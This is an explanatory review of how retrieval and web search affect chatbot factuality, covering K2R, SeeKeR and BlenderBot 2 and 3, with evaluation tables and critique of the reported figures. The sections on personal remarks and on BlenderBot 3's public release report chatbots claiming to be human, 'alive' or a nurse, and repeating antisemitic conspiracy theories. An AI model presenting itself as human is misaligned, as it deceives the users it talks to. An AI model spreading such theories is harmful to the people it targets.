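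Because the steps are separate, researchers can also replace the knowledge model without retraining the reply model. Adolphs and colleagues swapped in a question-answering model and tested the combination on real Google queries. On its own, the question-answering model gave the right answer 46.7% of the time, but its answers could be as terse as "2014". A RAG model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia conversed fluently but included the right answer in only 13.8% of its replies. The combination reached 39.0%, or 46.3% when the system favoured candidate replies that contained the predicted answer. In pairwise comparisons, crowdworkers found the combination more engaging than the question-answering model 67% of the time and more knowledgeable 66% of the time, although it got its answers from that same model. Many of them seem to have mistaken longer replies for better-informed ones.

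### SeeKeR: one network, three calls

Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, joined the search engine to K2R's two steps. The name SeeKeR stands for "Search-engine, Knowledge, Response". A single Transformer runs three times for each reply:

1. It reads the conversation and writes a search query. The search engine returns up to five pages.
2. It reads the conversation and the pages, and writes out the most relevant sentence or phrase.
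3. It reads the conversation and that sentence, and writes the reply.

The system uses the same weights for all three steps, so the input has to indicate which step to perform. For a search query, the system adds a special token to the end of the conversation. For a reply, it encloses the knowledge sentence between two other special tokens. The knowledge step has no special token, but its input differs from the others because it contains the retrieved pages.

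Each step has its own training data. The search step of the chatbot learned from about 35,000 queries that human wizards typed in Wizard of the Internet. The knowledge step used the gold sentences from both wizard datasets and several question-answering datasets whose answers appear in a known document. It also used ordinary chat datasets, where the target was a name or other term from earlier in the conversation that the human reply repeated. The reply step used the human replies from the wizard and chat datasets, plus one question-answering dataset with full-sentence answers. Shuster and colleagues left the other question-answering datasets out of this step because their answers are too short to teach conversation.

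### SeeKeR in conversation

Crowdworkers chatted with SeeKeR and the group's two earlier chatbots, BlenderBot 1 and BlenderBot 2, and rated about 800 replies from each. BlenderBot 1 has no search, and BlenderBot 2 searches the web but has no separate knowledge step. All three have roughly 3 billion parameters, but SeeKeR's first stage of training included a large amount of general text as well as the Reddit discussions that the BlenderBots had learned from. To account for this further advantage, Shuster and colleagues also tested versions of both BlenderBots with SeeKeR's pre-training.

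| Model | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 36.2% | 9.14% | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 27.9% | 4.21% | 83.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot 1, SeeKeR's pre-training | 36.3% | 4.84% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| BlenderBot 2, SeeKeR's pre-training | 67.9% | 4.49% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| SeeKeR | 46.5% | 3.94% | 90.4% | 78.5% |

SeeKeR's gains in knowledge and engagingness over the original BlenderBots were statistically significant. SeeKeR gave incorrect replies 3.94% of the time, compared with 4.21% for BlenderBot 2, but Shuster and colleagues did not mark that difference as significant.

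With new pre-training, BlenderBot 1's error rate fell from 9.14% to 4.84%, most of the way to SeeKeR's, even though it still had no search. Better pre-training could therefore explain most of SeeKeR's apparent gain in accuracy over BlenderBot 1. BlenderBot 2 with the same pre-training was knowledgeable far more often than SeeKeR, but the separate steps seem to have improved how well the knowledge fits into the conversation. Raters found SeeKeR's knowledgeable replies engaging 94.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the retrained BlenderBot 2. K2R's replies, by contrast, became duller, and the difference in judges and training data makes it hard to say why the results differ.

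SeeKeR's overall ratings at the end of each chat averaged 4.2 out of 5, between BlenderBot 1 at 4.1 and BlenderBot 2 at 4.4. Some of its conversations became lists of facts, or kept returning to chess after the other person had lost interest.

### SeeKeR on the news

The other experiment tested whether search could keep an ordinary language model up to date. Shuster and colleagues built SeeKeR versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that continues a given text. The training text had no human search queries, so they mostly used web page titles instead. The model read the beginning of a page and learned to predict its title. To train the knowledge step, they looked for a sentence on another page that resembled the next sentence of the text.

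They then took 100 topics from Wikipedia's list of current events for January 2022, such as the Rio Carnival and the prime minister of Haiti. Each model had to continue a sentence announcing recent developments on the topic. Annotators checked the results using web search and recorded whether each completion contained some true information, some false information (a hallucination), and anything about the previous two months. A completion could contain both true and false statements.

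| Model | Parameters | Some true | Hallucination | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 14% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 58% | 62% | 4% |
| SeeKeR, GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 34% | 54% | 13% |
| SeeKeR, GPT-2 Large | 762 million | 36% | 51% | 8% |
| SeeKeR, GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 43% | 58% | 15% |
| SeeKeR, GPT-2 XL, "January 2022" added to query | 1.5 billion | 43% | 51% | 19% |
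| SeeKeR, trained on dialogue and text | 3 billion | 55% | 42% | 19% |

The SeeKeR models built on GPT-2 hallucinated in 51–58% of completions, compared with 62% for GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. That gap is within sampling error because the test had only 100 topics, and GPT-3 gave true information more often. The comparison with GPT-2 itself is more convincing, because SeeKeR's hallucination rate was 14 to 20 points lower at each of the three sizes. The 3-billion-parameter SeeKeR did best. Its hallucination rate was 20 points lower than GPT-3's, and it gave true information almost as often.

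Even with search, only 15% of the completions were about recent events. Adding "January 2022" to the search query, the most direct remedy, raised the share to 19%.

In the chat experiment, crowdworkers marked only 2.9% of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies as factually incorrect, but on the news topics, annotators found false information in 42% of its completions. Every news prompt required a fact, whereas chat leaves room for opinions and questions, and the news annotators were looking things up. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap, but a low error rate in casual chat is clearly weak evidence of how reliable a model is when someone asks it for facts.

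The separate steps did not prevent one of the news failures, a completion about the theatre critic Terry Teachout. SeeKeR called him the author of *The New Jim Crow*, a book on mass incarceration by Michelle Alexander. The search had found a page that mentioned a book by each of them, and the model attached the wrong title to Teachout's name. Shuster and colleagues had the model reduce the pages to one short piece of knowledge to prevent such mix-ups, but this cannot help if the model makes the mix-up while writing that piece.

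In other cases, the source was wrong. SeeKeR gave a wrong birth year for the film director Wong Kar-wai because it copied the year from the film database IMDb, which listed a different year from Wikipedia.

### How current models learn to search

SeeKeR's chatbot learned to search by imitating people's queries, and it searched once per reply. Many newer models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out searches and is adjusted towards those that lead to a good result. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let a model search repeatedly as it reasoned and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training on browsing tasks that another model grades. *T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation and reinforcement learning, first training a model to imitate a stronger model's searches and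 then rewarding it for the share of the necessary evidence it found.

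## Do the results hold up outside the group's own tests?

Outside researchers have also found that retrieval makes a chatbot more accurate, but by less than the group's best-known figures suggest. Those figures are hard to compare even with each other. Both Shuster and colleagues and Komeili and colleagues tested BART, a 400-million-weight network, without retrieval. Judges in the first study found errors in 68.2% of its replies, while crowdworkers in the second found errors in 7.1%.

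### Why the error rates differ

The first network was trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and the second on Wizard of the Internet. The second network's chats also required fewer facts, because a question or an opinion is often a good enough reply when the topic is an invented character's interests. The crowdworkers rated only 38.6% of its replies knowledgeable, so many of the rest probably contained few facts to get wrong.

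The raters' instructions differed too. Shuster and colleagues' judges had to answer a question about errors for every reply, with "unclear" as an option. The crowdworkers, who also lacked the wizard's source, ticked only the labels that applied, so a rater who didn't check a claim would leave the factual-error box empty.

Crowdworkers' ratings also shift between rounds. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with the group's older chatbots again, in the same setting as before. The crowdworkers marked 5.1% of BlenderBot 1's replies as factually incorrect, compared with 9.1% in 2021. The share they called knowledgeable fell from 36.2% to 14.7%. Error rates from these tests are therefore useful mainly for comparing chatbots rated in the same round.

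Within Komeili and colleagues' own experiment, the error rate fell from 7.1% of 764 replies without search to 5.3% of 757 with it. If search made no difference, the best estimate of the shared rate would be 6.2%, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.062 × 0.938 × (1/764 + 1/757)) ≈ 0.0124

The observed difference of 0.018 is 1.46 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time, and the paper's threshold for significance is 1%. By the same calculation, the gains in knowledge, consistency and engagingness all meet that threshold, at 3.1, 4.1 and 5.2 standard errors. The formula also overstates significance because it treats replies from the same conversation as independent. The experiment doesn't establish Komeili and colleagues' conclusion that their models "generate less factually incorrect information".

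### An outside test of retrieval

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) independently tested BART on Wizard of Wikipedia in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*. Three experts judged 24% of 200 BART replies false and another 27% irrelevant to the conversation. In a second test, annotators used Google to check replies to 100 conversations on topics from the training data and 100 on new topics. On the new topics, BART's average factuality score was 0.82 out of 1, against 0.91 for KnowBART, which selects a Wikipedia passage before BART writes the reply.

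| Study | Conversations | Raters | Errors without retrieval | Errors with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuster and colleagues, 2021 | Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen topics | Researchers in the same lab | 68.2% | 7.9% (FiD-RAG) |
| Adolphs and colleagues | Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen topics | Expert annotators | 64% | 7% (K2R) |
| Sun and colleagues | Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen topics | Experts using Google | 18% | 9% (KnowBART) |
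| Komeili and colleagues | Live chat about a character's interests | Crowdworkers | 7.1% | 5.3% (web search) |

The three Wizard of Wikipedia studies roughly agree on how well models do with retrieval. They disagree about how badly BART does without it, and so about how much retrieval helps. Part of the reason may be that Sun and colleagues scored relevance separately, whereas the group's judges could count a muddled reply as a hallucination. The two teams also trained BART separately, and their versions may have produced replies of different lengths. Longer replies have more room for errors.

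Sun and colleagues' own method, MixCL, also helped, though it retrieves nothing when it replies. It trains BART to give low probability to confusing details, such as the birthplace of someone other than the person under discussion. MixCL scored 0.87 on unseen topics and 0.89 on seen ones, where KnowBART also scored 0.89.

### Human replies that go beyond their source

All the group's systems from Wizard of Wikipedia onwards learned from replies written by human wizards. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked whether the wizards kept to their sources. Two linguists compared 200 replies with the snippet the wizard had selected for each. They found unsupported material in 62% of the replies. Of the 200, 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content and 19.7% had no support at all. Trained crowdworkers then checked 4,000 replies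 in the same way and found unsupported material in 74.4%.

The paper measures hallucination by faithfulness, not truth, so it counts unsupported facts even when they are correct. It also counts opinions and personal experiences, which made up 50.9% of the cases. The wizards had seen dozens of other Wikipedia sentences as they wrote, and a fact from one of those would count as unsupported. Few of the human replies seem to have been false. Sun and colleagues' annotators checked human replies with Google and gave them average factuality scores of 0.98 on seen topics and 0.95 on unseen ones.

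The personal remarks are still a problem for training, because a chatbot can learn to repeat them. One wizard, asked about surfing, replied "I absolutely love to surf", which may well have been true but would be false coming from a chatbot. In a later experiment by the same researchers, a model trained on these conversations told its partner that it was a nurse.

Dziri and colleagues also tested three models trained on the dataset, giving each the correct snippet. They found unsupported material in 81.2% of replies from GPT-2 and 68.5% from DoHA, a BART-based model, compared with 62% for humans. With 200 replies per model, only GPT-2's excess over the human rate is too large to be explained by chance. The third model, CTRL, designed to stay close to the source, had a rate of 36.0%. But 42% of its replies, though faithful, were unhelpful, often because they copied the snippet without regard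 to the conversation.

The audit is good evidence that the training data encourages unsupported statements. But it doesn't contradict the finding that RAG and FiD-RAG produce fewer false statements, because none of the three models it tested was one of the group's retrieval models.

### Correcting the dataset

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) tested in *FaithDial* whether better data would help. They paid workers to remove unsupported material from 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and rewrite the wizard as a bot that admits when it doesn't know something. The surfing enthusiast became a "virtual bot" that cannot surf but can explain what surfers do. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. In a check of 500 corrected replies, 94.4% were faithful.

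Human raters found unsupported material in 55.8% of replies from a T5 model trained on the original conversations and 23.2% of replies from one trained on the corrected set. Some of the difference might come from testing on corrected conversations, which resemble the second model's training data. However, the rate also roughly halved on the original Wizard of Wikipedia test, from 48.0% to 24.2%.

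The models' faithful replies were more engaging with the corrected data. Raters scored these replies for engagingness from 1 to 4, and the average rose from 1.72 to 2.33. This is encouraging because some of the most accurate models in the group's own experiments were less engaging. But the scores leave out unfaithful replies, so they don't show how engaging each model was overall.

Even with corrected data and the right snippet in its input, T5 added unsupported material to almost a quarter of its replies. An automatic classifier trained on the FaithDial annotations flagged only 4.3% of them, so such tools can greatly underestimate the problem.

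### BlenderBot 2

Facebook released BlenderBot 2 in July 2021. It combined Komeili and colleagues' search system with a long-term memory, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. Facebook AI Research's announcement, *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), reported that hallucinations fell from 9.1% of replies with BlenderBot 1 to 3.0% with BlenderBot 2.

The 3.0% error rate applies when the chatbot uses web search throughout. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, a page on the group's software platform, also reports a 6.0% error rate for the same model when it chose whether to search the web, consult its memory or do neither. Only this second mode used both of the advertised features. The announcement didn't include the 6.0% figure.

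Weston was optimistic in public. In Engadget's *Facebook’s BlenderBot chat AI no longer has the mental capacity of a goldfish*, he said that BlenderBot 2 was "limited only by what a powerful search engine can provide". If information was on the web, he added, "there is no reason BlenderBot 2 cannot discuss this". But he also said that the system needed more common-sense reasoning to avoid confusing, for example, a film's director with its producer. The launch post, which VentureBeat attributes to Weston and Kurt Shuster, was more cautious and acknowledged that some hallucinations remained.

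The group's own experiments had already shown that the search engine was not the only limit, since the model sometimes made mistakes even with the right page. *There is no rose without a thorn* (Lee, Shim and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in chats with BlenderBot 2. When asked for the real name of Faker, a professional video-game player, the model wrote a sensible query and found a page with the name, Lee Sang-hyeok, but did not include it in its answer. In another chat, it correctly said that Einstein had three children but then described them as "two sons and two daughters". It also struggled to use information in tables.

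In other cases, the chatbot gave wrong information without searching, as it did about the film *Doctor Strange*. It also seldom searched on the first turn of a conversation. Lee and colleagues attribute this to training on conversations that open with small talk.

They also criticized the design for having no step that checks whether a retrieved page is accurate. The safety classifier looks for offensive content, not false claims. When they asked which club Lionel Messi played for, the chatbot relied on an article that assumed he would move to Inter Miami, which he had not done at the time. Such cases were rare in their chats, and most of the failures they describe came from how the model handled the search. Their examples illustrate possible failures but do not measure how often they occur.

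### BlenderBot 3 in the laboratory

BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, is based on the step-by-step design of K2R and SeeKeR, but it first determines whether to search. In training, the target for the knowledge step was always copied word for word from a source, to discourage fabrication. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as SeeKeR or BlenderBot 2.

Crowdworkers marked 2.1% of BlenderBot 3's replies as factually incorrect, compared with 3.1% for BlenderBot 2, 3.8% for SeeKeR and 5.1% for BlenderBot 1. Shuster and colleagues mark the improvements over SeeKeR and BlenderBot 1 as significant, but not the one over BlenderBot 2. Meta AI (2022) nevertheless announced that BlenderBot 3 was factually incorrect 47% less often than BlenderBot 2. A fall from 3.1% to 2.1% is a reduction of about 32%. BlenderBot 2's rate is about 48% higher than BlenderBot 3's,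 so Meta AI may have divided the difference by 2.1 instead of 3.1.

A second test, more informative about search, compared BlenderBot 3's answers to questions about recent news with those of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without search. Raters judged BlenderBot 3 more current in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%, but they rated the two about equally truthful, at 51% to 49%. InstructGPT often avoided errors by replying that it had no information about the topic. BlenderBot 3 gave more information but sometimes copied details that were wrong or out of date.

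### BlenderBot 3 in public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website, partly to collect feedback for training. Users could click on a message to see the search query and text used to produce it.

Reporters found serious errors within days. Fortune (2022) described screenshots from the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Jeff Horwitz in which the chatbot said Donald Trump was still president, more than 18 months after he had left office. It made the same claim to Thorbecke (2022), who reported in *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* that it also said it was "alive" and "human" and had an Asian wife. Bloomberg (2022) reported that it repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and claimed Trump had won the 2020 election.

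A web search could have shown who was president, but BlenderBot 3 decides for each message whether to search, and it can pick a bad page when it does. The claims about its private life are the kind of personal remark that Dziri and colleagues had found in the wizards' replies. These claims may have come from Wizard of Wikipedia, but BlenderBot 3 also trained on PersonaChat, a dataset in which people play invented characters.

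Meta defended the release (Meyer, 2022). Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" to see but argued that public demonstrations were necessary for building robust systems. She also said that users had flagged 0.11% of the first 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic, based on feedback from a quarter of participants.

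Neither the reporters' examples nor the users' flags give an error rate. Reporters publish the worst replies they can get, and users flag only the errors they notice and choose to report. Meta AI did not publish a fact-checked sample of the public conversations, which would have shown how often the chatbot was wrong in ordinary use.

### Assistants with web search since 2025

Web search is now a standard feature of commercial assistants, and it can greatly improve their accuracy on questions with short, checkable answers. OpenAI reported in *New tools for building agents* (2025) that GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions in its SimpleQA benchmark correctly without search, while a version with search answered 90% correctly. OpenAI had deliberately chosen questions that language models find difficult.

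News questions are a harder test, because the answer may be changing and sources may disagree. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters rate about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, including serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Access to current pages was not enough to make the answers reliable, though the study did not compare the assistants with versions that lacked search, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

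Weston's later work on factuality moved from retrieving text to changing how the model handles its own claims. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers them separately and revises the draft, without using a search engine. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which Weston also co-wrote, used reinforcement learning to reward accurate, detailed and relevant answers, and cut the hallucination rate by an average of 23 percentage points across six benchmarks.
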